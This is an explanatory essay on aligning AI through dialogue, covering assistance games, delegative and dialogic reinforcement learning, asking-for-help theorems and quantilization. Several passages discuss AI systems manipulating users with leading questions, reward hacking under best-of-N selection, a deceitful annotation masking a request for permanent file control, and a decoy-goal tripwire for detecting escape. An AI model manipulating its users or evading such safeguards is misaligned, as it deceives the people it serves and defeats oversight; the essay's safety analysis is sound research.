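# Aligning AI Through Dialogue Between Humans and Machines

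## What it means to align an AI by talking with it

Aligning an AI means getting it to act on what people want from it, including what they never wrote down. Most methods infer what people want from their behaviour or from the scores they give an AI's outputs. A smaller group of proposals relies mainly on conversation, in which the AI asks questions and a person answers, or the AI makes a claim and a person questions it.

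A user tells the assistant on their phone to "clear out my old photos". The phone is nearly full, and the user has not opened most of the pictures in years. The user also plans to make an album of family holidays for a sister's birthday, but has not started it. An assistant that only watches sees thousands of unopened files and can reasonably infer that nobody will miss them. An assistant that proposes a batch for deletion and gets a thumbs-down learns that something was wrong with the proposal, but not whether it was the year, the number of pictures or the timing of the interruption. An assistant that asks "Do you have plans for any of these?" can learn about the album from a one-line answer.

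Dialogue serves three purposes in these proposals, and a design that serves one well may not help with the others. First, it conveys values and beliefs to the AI, such as the user's wish for the album and their knowledge that an old laptop holds copies of everything from before 2020. Second, it helps people check the AI's claims. When the assistant reports that 3,000 of the photos are exact duplicates, the user can ask to see some of the pairs. Third, it supplies a training signal, as when a developer uses the transcript, including the user's complaints, to adjust the model for the next user. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list of what users and AI agents need to tell each other: what to achieve and which preferences to respect, how the agent should help a person verify its behaviour, and what it should do differently next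 time.

Talking is one of several ways to convey an intention to a machine. In *Why everyone should learn a little programming*, the computer scientist Michael Littman groups these ways under four verbs. People *tell* a computer what to do when they write code. They *explain* when they specify the objective and leave the steps to the machine, and they *demonstrate* when they supply examples of inputs with the right outputs. They *inspire* when the machine works out a rule that would account for their choices and applies it to new cases. Littman's example is driving directions. People mostly like short routes but will go a little further to avoid turns. Nobody can say exactly how much further, so engineers infer the trade-off from the routes that drivers pick.

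People instructing each other freely mix rules and examples. In the AIhub interview *Code to Joy* (2023), Littman describes a dishwasher manual that gives a rule for what goes in the top rack and then lists items that fit it. He complains that programming is all rules and machine learning is all examples, although rules and examples make up for each other's weaknesses. A description alone can be ambiguous, and examples alone leave the listener to guess the intent. People already combine the two in conversation, which is a fair part of its appeal as a way to instruct AI.

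### The reinforcement learning that the proposals use

Most of the formal proposals use terms from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience which behaviour earns the most reward. The underlying model is the Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it with four parts: a set of world states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) that scores each action in each state. In one of the paper's examples, a robot that tries to move east does so with probability 0.9 and moves west with probability 0.1.

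A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does, given everything it has seen so far. The agent looks for the policy with the highest total reward, which may not be the one its designer intended. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook case about a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. If the robot gets 1 point per patch, cleaning a room with five patches and stopping earns 5 points, while cleaning it ten times and dumping the dirt back out in between earns 50. The second policy is optimal, and the mistake is in the reward function.

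When a task has no fixed end, the sum of rewards could be infinite. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, because a γ closer to 1 gives later rewards more weight.

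Often the agent cannot see the state it is in. Kaelbling and colleagues' illustration of this partial observability has an agent standing before two doors. Behind one is a tiger (−100 for opening it) and behind the other a prize (+10). The agent can also listen, at a cost of 1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. It has to act on a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state:

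- With no information, opening a door is worth (−100 + 10)/2 = −45, so listening is far better.
- After one growl from the left, the tiger is there with probability 0.85. Opening the right-hand door is now worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, and the agent should still listen.
- After a second growl from the left the probability is about 0.97 and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7.

The best long-run plan is for the agent to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If it hears the tiger on the correct side only 65% of the time, the difference needs to be five.

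This model treats actions that change the world and actions that gather information the same way. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that stops to ask questions. Asking takes time and energy but brings information, and the robot weighs it against every other action on the same scale. If we replace the tiger with a user's unknown goal and the growls with the user's answers, the model is already a crude theory of when an AI should ask.

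Regret measures a learner's performance as the difference between the expected reward of the best policy and that of the agent's own policy. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, scales total discounted reward by (1 − γ), so that an agent earning 1 at every step has a total of 1. In Kosoy's simplest environment, action a earns 1 each time, while taking action b once leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. With γ = 0.99, an agent that tries b on its first move ends with a total of 0.01 and a regret of 0.99. If it had lost only one early reward, its regret would have been at most 0.01. Without the scaling, regret tends to rise with γ, as *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) points out, because a more patient agent has a longer future in which to lose reward.

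### The assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning, the technique behind Littman's driving directions, observes behaviour and infers the reward function that would make that behaviour optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using it alone. The first is that a robot that watches someone make their morning coffee and adopts the inferred reward will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of maximizing the *person's* reward. The deeper flaw is that the technique assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching, but a person who knows that a robot is learning should act differently. They might explain the steps or show where the spare beans are, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

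Their remedy is a game with two players, a human H and a robot R, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It is the standard base case of what researchers now call assistance games. A game consists of:

- a set S of world states, with actions Aᴴ for the human and Aᴿ for the robot;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which depends on what both of them do;
- a set Θ of possible goals, of which one, θ, is the true one;
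- a single reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), whose value both players receive;
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ) over starting states and goals, and a discount factor γ.

The starting state and θ are drawn at random from the prior. The human sees θ, but the robot does not. At each step, both see the state, act, and receive the same reward. The robot's ignorance of θ lowers that reward, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though neither is programmed to. An earlier model by Alan Fern and colleagues also had a helper that could not see the goal, but it treated the human as part of the environment, so the human in that model had no incentive to teach.

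The photo request fits the game with two goals. Either the user only wants space, or the user wants space and also needs the holiday pictures. The rewards here are invented for illustration:

| Action | User only wants space | User needs the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all old photos | 10 | −40 |
| Delete exact duplicates only | 4 | 4 |

The user never opens the files, so the assistant gives the album a probability of 0.1. Deleting everything then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, and deleting duplicates has a value of 4, so an assistant that cannot ask should delete everything. Now suppose it can ask one question, which subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome, and the user answers truthfully. If the assistant learns that there are no plans, it deletes everything for a value of 10, and if it learns about the album, it deletes only the duplicates for a value of 4. Weighted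 by their probabilities, these outcomes average 9.4, or 8.4 after subtracting 1 for the question. An assistant that knew the goal from the start would average 9.4, so the expected regret is 4.4 for guessing and 1 for asking. With these numbers, asking is better than acting without asking whenever the probability of an album is between about 2% and 83%.

The human's role in the game is less obvious, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate it with an example. The human makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, a human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot infers that it should make 90 staples, worth 45.9. Making one of each instead loses the human 0.02, but if the robot reads that choice as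 near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's less valuable pair therefore leads to a higher total. In a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward settings per condition, demonstrations chosen to teach the robot did better on every measure the paper used than demonstrations chosen to score well, though an algorithm played the human throughout.

Planning for two players with private information is generally extremely hard. Here the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game reduces to a partially observable problem for a single agent, with one hidden state for each combination of world state and goal. The robot needs to remember nothing about the past except its current belief about θ. Even so, early work handled only tiny problems. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik,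 Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human act perfectly rationally. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that the handful of games others had studied had around ten or fewer possible reward parameters, and takes on an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) has since rebuilt the game around chat messages.

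In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), Hadfield-Menell says the model is not an accurate picture of reality and lists fixed preferences and a fully observable world among its simplifications. Later versions relax some of these assumptions. For example, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the preference change from round to round. It is harder to give up the assumption that θ already exists, complete, in the user's head before anyone asks about it.

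### Learning from human feedback

The proposals are presented in contrast to reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes this method as a loop of three processes. The current policy produces stretches of behaviour and improves by ordinary reinforcement learning; people compare pairs of those stretches and pick the one they prefer; and supervised learning fits a reward function to their picks. For a chatbot, the stretches are whole answers. The fitted function is called a reward model, and it serves as a learned stand-in for what people want. The usual fitting rule sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B to 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the model's scores for the two answers. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Comparisons are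 cheap to collect, and the method suits the many cases where people recognise a good answer but could not have described one. But a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and the person has no way to give a reason for it.

### Why talk, and why worry

The strongest reason to want more than ratings is that people can state goals they do not yet act on. To an observer, a smoker who wants to quit looks like someone who wants cigarettes. The birthday album leaves no trace in the phone's logs. People can also state conditions and exceptions ("delete anything from work, unless Maria is in it") that would take a great many ratings to convey. Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP that inverse reinforcement learning cannot represent such statements as descriptions of a goal. When you speak to such a system, you "just show the system how you would like it to talk". Words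 count as instructions only if the speaker chooses them for their effect on the AI and the AI interprets them that way.

But people are poor sources about themselves. They answer vaguely, contradict earlier answers, or have never thought about the question. In the same interview, Hadfield-Menell says human cognitive limits are probably among the biggest constraints on how much people can communicate about their goals. In the photo example, if the user's answer is right only 80% of the time, asking is still worth 6.44, compared with 5 for guessing. Below about 65%, the assistant does better not to ask. The assistant also has to know how reliable the answers are. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning what they liked, and found that an assistant that ignored this could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

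Manipulation is a different kind of problem because the AI itself makes the answers unreliable. In the assistance game it has no incentive to do this, because the reward depends on θ, which leading questions can't change. A real system trains on a stand-in for that reward built from what people say, which leading questions can change. "You don't need these any more, do you?" will get more yeses than a neutral question, and if yeses raise the score, training will favour the leading version. Every channel that lets users explain more to an AI also gives the AI more ways to influence their explanations, and researchers have already found cases of this in systems trained on user feedback.

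## Delegative reinforcement learning, in which the AI asks a human to act

In delegative reinforcement learning, the AI can consult a person only by asking them to act in its place. In a 2019 paper, Kosoy proves that a learner with this one option can avoid irreversible mistakes and still come close to the best possible policy. No learner can guarantee that through trial and error alone.

Kosoy's environment with one safe action and one trap is like a machine with two levers. In world A, lever a earns 1 at every step and lever b wrecks the machine for good. In world B, the levers swap roles. Before its first pull, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in. Suppose its first pull is b with probability q. Wrecking the machine at once causes a regret of 0.99 when γ = 0.99, so the expected regret is at least 0.99q in world A and at least 0.99(1 − q) in world B. These bounds add up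 to 0.99, so the expected regret must be at least 0.495 in one of the worlds. Making the agent more patient doesn't help, because this bound approaches 0.5 as γ approaches 1. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Most regret bounds avoid the problem of traps by assumption. Some authors assume that there are none, and others let the agent start afresh after each episode. Authors also commonly compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent can meet this standard perfectly well after it has wrecked the machine. Kosoy adds that algorithms with low regret in this sense explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter, which might be tolerable in a simulator but not in surgery.

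### When the agent delegates

The agent therefore needs outside knowledge, which people have for any task they can already do. Much of that knowledge is hard to write down, so Kosoy adds a human advisor who can take over for a single move. The idea predates Kosoy's work. In *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, Clouse (1996) worked on combining the two kinds of learning, and Kosoy credits Clouse with the name "ask for help" for this setting.

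The agent is given the possible states, the possible actions and the reward of each state, but not how actions change the state or how the advisor behaves. It starts with N hypotheses, each pairing a transition function with a policy for the advisor, and assigns each a probability of 1/N. At every step, the agent either acts or delegates to the advisor. If it delegates, the advisor picks from the same set of actions, which have the same effects as when the agent takes them, and the agent observes the action and the resulting state.

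The advisor has to be "ε-sane", meaning that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value and, in every state, has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. The second condition is weak, because ε can be small.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Every T steps, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
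2. Before each action, it goes through the hypotheses still on its list. If the advisor would never take that action in that state under one of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
3. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and any choice the advisor made.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

The second step uses the advisor's habits as a safety test. Since a sane advisor never enters a trap, any action the advisor might take is safe, even if the agent hasn't seen the advisor take it.

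Suppose, for example, that the machine has a third option, waiting, which is harmless in both worlds and earns 0.5. The advisor is cautious, waiting 80% of the time and otherwise pulling the right lever. The agent starts by giving each world a 50% probability and draws world A, where the best policy is to pull a. In world B the advisor would never pull a, so the agent delegates. If the advisor waits, the agent learns nothing, because the advisor waits equally often in both worlds. If the advisor pulls a, the agent rules out world B and never needs to delegate again. This takes five delegations on average, each with an expected loss of 0.4. With T = 1, the total regret is about 0.02 at γ = 0.99 and 0.002 at γ = 0.999.

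With two such machines, each of which could be wired either way, there are four hypotheses, and the need to delegate disappears one machine at a time:

| Evidence so far | Hypotheses left | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Delegate | Delegate |
| Advisor pulled a on the first machine | 2 | Act | Delegate |
| Advisor also pulled b on the second | 1 | Act | Act |

The agent can also learn without the advisor's help. Suppose a lamp on a machine is lit 90% of the time in world A and 10% of the time in world B. If the agent sees it lit three times in a row, the probability of world B falls from 0.5 to 0.0014. With η = 0.01, the agent discards world B and pulls lever a, even if it has never seen the advisor touch it. Kosoy intends this because an agent that refused every small risk might go on delegating forever.

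Five delegations is a lot for one bit of information, namely which lever is fatal. An advisor who reliably avoids that lever could presumably just say which one it is, but in this setting the advisor can only act. Kosoy's later proposal, dialogic RL, lets the AI ask the advisor questions.

### The regret bound and why it holds

For γ close enough to 1, Kosoy's bound holds whichever of the N hypotheses is true:

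Reg(γ) < C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t̄ + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

Here C is an unspecified constant, |A| is the number of actions, and t̄ measures how much harm a recoverable mistake can do, averaged over the hypotheses. Regret goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient, but slowly. Cutting the bound tenfold requires shrinking 1 − γ by a factor of 10,000. That same change lengthens the agent's horizon 10,000-fold but raises the bound on the number of delegations only about tenfold, so the share of steps on which the agent delegates goes to zero. Doubling the number of hypotheses roughly triples the regret bound.

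The bound is also very loose. For the single machine with a waiting option, even if C were 1, the bound would drop below 0.1 only for γ above about 0.9999998, or a horizon of about five million steps. The actual regret is already down to 0.02 at a horizon of a hundred steps.

An agent that always delegated would also avoid traps, but it would perform only as well as its advisor. In the example, it would earn 0.6 per step, so its regret would be 0.4 at any γ. The theorem is interesting because the agent learns to avoid traps from the advisor and then outperforms the advisor.

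Corollaries like this one hide where the regret comes from. The underlying theorem bounds the average regret over the hypotheses by a constant times the sum of four terms, which correspond to four ways of losing reward:

- **ηN** covers the chance that the agent discards the true hypothesis. As long as it doesn't, every action it takes is one the real advisor might take, so it never enters a trap.
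- **t̄/T** is the cost of changing plans every T steps.
- **√((1 − γ) · T · ln N / η)** is the reward lost by following wrong hypotheses. A wrong hypothesis costs reward only if the rewards differ from what it predicts, and then the agent learns from the difference.
- **(1 − γ) · T · (ln N / η²) · (1/ε + |A|)** is the cost of delegating.

The main step of the proof is bounding the last term. When the agent delegates because it is unsure about a particular action, the advisor takes that action more than a fraction ε of the time under hypotheses with a combined probability of at least η, and never takes it under others whose combined probability is also at least η. Watching the advisor therefore yields an expected amount of information of at least the order of ηε. The agent can't expect to learn more than its initial uncertainty, ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of the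 order of ln N/(ηε). If η shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink at the same rate. The agent has to fix η and T in advance for a particular γ.

### How much the assumptions carry

Kosoy's result is a theorem, and Kosoy reports no experiment. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, ran experiments on a related problem, training simulated robots to detect and avoid irreversible states, such as an object pushed off a table, and to call for help after entering one. Their method needed less training data and fewer interventions than existing methods. But these states are not traps in Kosoy's sense, because the robots can recover once somebody picks the object up again.

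The assumption that the human and the AI can take the same actions is reasonable for software. For example, an assistant and a user can delete photos in the same way. The assumption is much less reasonable for a machine that moves faster or more precisely than a person can, because the person can't show it what a safe move looks like.

Competence is a bigger problem, because the advisor has to be sane in *every* state, including states that the AI's own plans have brought about. Someone who normally runs a chemical plant safely may not do so when they take over halfway through a procedure that the AI devised and they don't understand. The definition is also stricter than it looks. If a leak has a 1% chance of flooding the plant each hour, every hour of delay destroys long-run value, so a sane advisor must already know the best way to stop it. MIRI's *New paper* (2019), an announcement from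 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Kosoy was a research associate, mentions a variant for such cases in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the advisor could not mitigate alone. Kosoy's later timeline-driven scheme requires even less of the person.

The list of hypotheses must also include the true environment. Suppose lever a is safe in dry weather and fatal in damp weather, and no hypothesis includes the weather. The advisor pulls a on a dry day, the agent concludes that a is always safe, and on the first damp day it pulls a without asking. Its safety test fails because it checks the action only against its own hypotheses. A longer list would help, but the bound grows as N^1.5, and any list of complete descriptions of the real world would be impractically long.

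A less obvious limitation is that the agent knows the reward function from the start, so it learns how the world works but nothing about what the user wants. In Kosoy's earlier *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the advisor knew the reward, which made the setting a special case of the assistance game. However, the proof required an advisor whose most likely action was always the best one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a post from October 2017, weakened that requirement but let the agent observe the reward, which is a large concession if the goal is to align an AI with somebody's values.

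The approach has more to offer on manipulation. If tampering with the reward or with the advisor's answers counts as a trap, an agent that avoids traps won't do it. MIRI describes a result, which Kosoy left out of the paper for lack of space, that under certain assumptions neither the agent nor its advisor ever causes corruption. These assumptions exclude an advisor who can be talked into a corrupt state, because such an advisor is not sane in the required sense.

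### Later theorems on asking for help

Later authors usually call the advisor a mentor, and most aim for an agent that does as well as the mentor, whereas Kosoy aims for the best possible policy. One line of work keeps Bayesian reasoning but drops the finite list of states. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), the agent leaves all exploration to a mentor and learns to collect at least as much reward as the mentor. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the agent judges its plans by a worst-case estimate and defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better. The paper assumes almost nothing about the mentor, but its guarantee means little if the mentor is reckless.

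Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar caution more simply. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as −L possible. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from an unprecedented plan and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random, with a probability per step that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million. They prove that the agent comes close to or beats its best mentor on all but slightly more than T^(2/3) of the first T steps. They also prove that it never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. The list of possible environments can now be infinite, but it must still include the true one.

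*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that does not use Bayesian inference and needs no list of possible worlds. It does need to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and to have a measure of how similar two situations are. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is probably safe in a similar one, with a possible error proportional to the distance between them. The agent asks for help again when its situation is far from any it has already asked about.

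Similarity alone isn't enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the range of situations into more small sections than the agent can ask about, with the right action varying independently from one section to the next, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, and these risks compound. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes, the agent's *total* extra chance of catastrophe and its rate of asking both go to zero as the time horizon grows.

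That paper dealt only with avoiding catastrophe and left open whether an agent could also earn high reward. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues showed that it could in environments with infinitely many states. Unlike Kosoy, they don't assume a finite state space or a list of possible worlds. Both allow a mentor who is often suboptimal, but Plaut and colleagues also allow an unsafe one, since they measure regret against the mentor. Kosoy's agent can surpass its advisor, but Plaut and colleagues don't guarantee that theirs can.

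The generality of their approach also makes their bounds much weaker. If n numbers describe a situation, the bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for n = 1 and more than 500,000 for n = 10. Their agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to knowing exactly when a situation is unfamiliar, and they acknowledge that this is a major open problem. Current AI systems have neither a reliable sense of the unfamiliar nor what Kosoy requires, a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, though the first seems easier to approximate.

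All these results need a person who is available whenever the agent asks. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, doubt that every deployed system can have one, and study an agent that can only act or abstain. They prove that an agent that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret, and that if every situation is far from anything familiar, no agent can guarantee low regret. Between these extremes, their cautious algorithm learns, provided that its situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It needs no mentor because abstaining always earns exactly 0. That assumption is reasonable when abstaining means leaving old photos alone, but not when it means letting go of the wheel on a motorway.

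## Dialogic reinforcement learning, in which the AI asks formal questions

In Kosoy's later proposal, dialogic reinforcement learning, the AI can ask the user about the world ("How likely is it that lever b wrecks the machine?") and about what the user wants. The delegative agent had to start out knowing what the user wanted. The dialogic AI aims to do nearly as well in the long run as an agent that started with everything the user knows, including the user's values.

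Kosoy calls the description preliminary, and it includes no experiment and no theorem about the design as a whole. We can therefore assess only the reasoning behind each part.

### Formal questions and their annotations

The AI writes its questions in a formal language, which Kosoy calls F. Statements in F are about a model of the world as the AI sees it. The model covers what the AI can observe and do, what the user values, and corruption, meaning any process that manipulates the user or makes the user's answers unreliable. It also covers the conversation, including how the user usually replies. The AI can therefore ask about its own questions, for example how likely a certain wording is to mislead the user.

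In F, the AI can ask for the probability of a statement or the expected value of a number. The answer has one meaning, and the AI can use the number directly in its calculations. If it instead asks "Do you need these photos?" and hears "no", it has to guess whether the user meant this week or the next ten years. Kosoy leaves open how the model represents values. The simplest option is a score for what the AI observes, but users also care about things the AI can't observe, such as whether a sister likes her birthday present, and their preferences may change over time.

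Questions about anything important would be far too complex for a user to read in F. The AI therefore attaches an annotation, which explains the question in ordinary language and tries to convince the user that the explanation is accurate. The user accepts, rejects or grades the annotation and, if it is right and they know the answer, also answers the question. Keeping these two kinds of feedback separate matters because the AI would treat an answer to a misunderstood question as evidence about something the user never considered, which can be worse than getting no answer.

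The user and the AI build up a shared vocabulary in stages, each defining new terms using terms they already agree on. They might first settle what counts as a copy of a photo, then define a *safe* copy as one on a device the user can still open, and a photo as *lost* when no safe copy remains. Some concepts are easier to convey by example, which Kosoy also allows if the AI generalizes from the examples using a fairly restricted class of functions. The restriction matters because a class rich enough to fit anything could include functions that are agents with their own goals.

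Misunderstandings can add up in such a vocabulary. If a question depends on 20 terms and the user has an independent 2% chance of misunderstanding each one, the chance that they misunderstand at least one is about 33%. Kosoy sees a strong connection between designing annotations and transparency research, which tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable to people. Transparency is itself an open problem, and dialogic RL depends on progress in it.

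### One question from start to finish

Take the assistant that the user has asked to clear out old photos. It is considering deleting everything more than two years old, and it writes this question:

P(∃ x ∈ Old, ∃ t ∈ [now, now + 1 year] : Wants(user, x, t))

The symbol ∃ means "there is", so the question asks for the probability that there is some photo in the set Old, and some time in the coming year, such that the user wants that photo at that time. The exchange might go as follows:

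1. The assistant's annotation reads: "How likely is it that, in the next year, you'll want any of the photos you took more than two years ago?"
2. The assistant also produces an argument against its own annotation, pointing out that Old includes 400 pictures that other people sent.
3. The user rejects the annotation. The assistant changes it to "any photo on this phone that is more than two years old, whoever took it", and the user accepts.
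4. The user remembers the album for their sister and answers 99%.

With the invented rewards from the earlier example, the value of deleting everything falls from 5 to 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 40 = −39.5. Deleting only exact duplicates still has a value of 4, so the assistant does that.

The assistant can ask about facts in the same language. The user believes an old laptop holds copies of everything from before 2020. Suppose the user certainly needs the pictures, and deleting the pre-2020 ones from the phone is worth 7 if the laptop copies are readable and −40 if they aren't. If the user is 99% sure of the copies, deleting is worth about 6.5, which beats 4. At 90%, it is worth only 2.3. The break-even point is about 94%, so a user who is less sure than that might benefit from switching on the laptop to check.

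Asking about every photo would soon become tiresome. Kosoy assumes the user's knowledge is regular enough to learn, so she expects the AI to predict many answers instead of asking.

### Quantilization against malicious questions

An AI that searches for questions it expects to lead to high reward may find some that manipulate the user into giving convenient answers. The AI's model of corruption is supposed to count against such questions, but the AI knows little about corruption at the start, so a thorough search would tend to find the questions where that model is wrong.

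Kosoy's remedy is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. The AI starts from a distribution that people trust, ranks the options by expected reward, and picks at random from the best fraction q, weighting options as the trusted distribution does. When q is 1, it samples from the trusted distribution. As q approaches 0, it picks only the best option that the distribution allows.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the safety guarantee as a lemma. If an option has probability D under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer that samples from the best fraction q of that distribution picks the option with probability at most D/q. Suppose harmful questions have a combined probability of one in a billion under the trusted distribution, and the AI samples from its best ten-thousandth. Even if every harmful question falls in that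 top group, the chance of asking one is at most 10⁻⁹/10⁻⁴, or one in 100,000. An AI that always asked its top-ranked question could ask a harmful one every time.

Whether one in 100,000 is low enough depends on the stakes and on how often the AI asks. The chance of at least one harmful question is at most about 1% over 1,000 independent questions and 63% over 100,000. As MIRI explains in its summary of Taylor's paper, drawing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much expected harm as drawing from the trusted distribution itself, and no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm does better.

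Everything rests on Kosoy's assumption that finding a useful question takes much less optimization than finding a malicious one. Suppose harmful questions stay at one in a billion and the AI sets q so that useful questions fill nearly all of the top group:

| Useful questions under the trusted distribution | q | Highest possible chance of a harmful question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 100,000 |
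| 1 in 1 million | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 10 |

In the last case, the AI could keep q at 10⁻⁴ and remain safe, but then at most one in 10,000 of its questions would be useful. If useful questions are nearly as rare as harmful ones, no value of q gives both safety and useful questions.

Conversations make the assumption harder to satisfy. A manipulation might take three questions, each harmless alone and each with a probability of one in 1,000, so the whole sequence has a probability of one in a billion. An AI that quantilizes each question separately with q = 10⁻⁴ could still ask all three with certainty, because each is common enough to fill the top group. Quantilizing over whole conversations would restore the limit of one in 100,000. But if each useful question has a probability of one in 10,000, a conversation of three useful questions has a probability of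 one in a trillion, rarer than the manipulation.

MIRI likewise reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, Kosoy extends the method to sequences of decisions by replacing the unknown cost of one choice with an unknown penalty in the reward function. Computing the resulting policy takes only polynomial time, so it isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. But the penalty applies to individual steps, so it captures gradual manipulation only if the state records its progress.

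The trusted distribution also has to be trustworthy. For a related scheme that quantilizes debates, Kosoy suggests treating all utterances as equally likely, favouring those that a short and fast program could produce, or imitating human debaters. Imitation is the most natural source of trust, but there is no large record of people asking questions in a formal language. Quantilization can't repair a bad source. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, find the same limit in language models that generate many answers and return the highest-scoring one. If 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, pass its safety filter and outscore every safe answer, then picking the best of 100 returns an unsafe one at least 63% of the time. Staying close to the original distribution limits this amplification but does not remove the unsafe answers that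 the filter lets through.

Choosing q is also a practical problem. Developers of today's models face a roughly similar choice when they decide how strongly to select among candidate outputs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a threshold beyond which stronger selection distorts a model's output without increasing true reward. Selection that is too weak brings little benefit. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot controller with no selection completed 43.8% of its tasks safely. Softer selection among 75 candidates added 8 to 9 percentage points at its better settings, but very soft selection lost most of that gain.

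For AIs that carry out a defined task, Kosoy suggests starting close to the trusted distribution and selecting more strongly only until the AI meets a performance target. To detect a failed assumption, the designers can add a harmless decoy goal that is harder than the task but easier than a real attack. For example, if an AI that should have no internet access sends a specified innocuous message to a specified address before it has solved the task, attacks are easier than the designers thought. A question interface could use the same method, although it is less obvious what a harmless manipulation of the user would look like.

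Carey's theory and experiments suggest some caution about how much quantilization helps. The guarantee allows whatever the AI's score leaves out to be arbitrarily bad but not arbitrarily good. Manipulation fits, since it is a hidden harm. If the missing part can be hugely good as well as hugely bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with misleading scores, using human play as the trusted distribution. In all three, they beat agents that maximized the score. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping robot game and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one of the three where the theory's guarantee applied.

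In dialogic RL, quantilization is supposed to matter most at the beginning. As the AI learns what corrupts the user, it can better avoid malicious questions and choose more useful ones.

### Protecting the annotations, the actions and the answers

Even a harmless question can come with a deceitful annotation. "May I tidy up photos you never look at?" might accompany a formal question about giving the assistant permanent control over the user's files. Kosoy's safeguard is to have the AI also argue against its own annotation, which is how the 400 pictures in the example were caught. The idea comes from debate, where competing arguments help a human judge decide. It works if a misleading annotation is easier to expose than to defend. The user still can't read F, so if the annotation and the argument against it leave out the same fact, the user has no way to notice.

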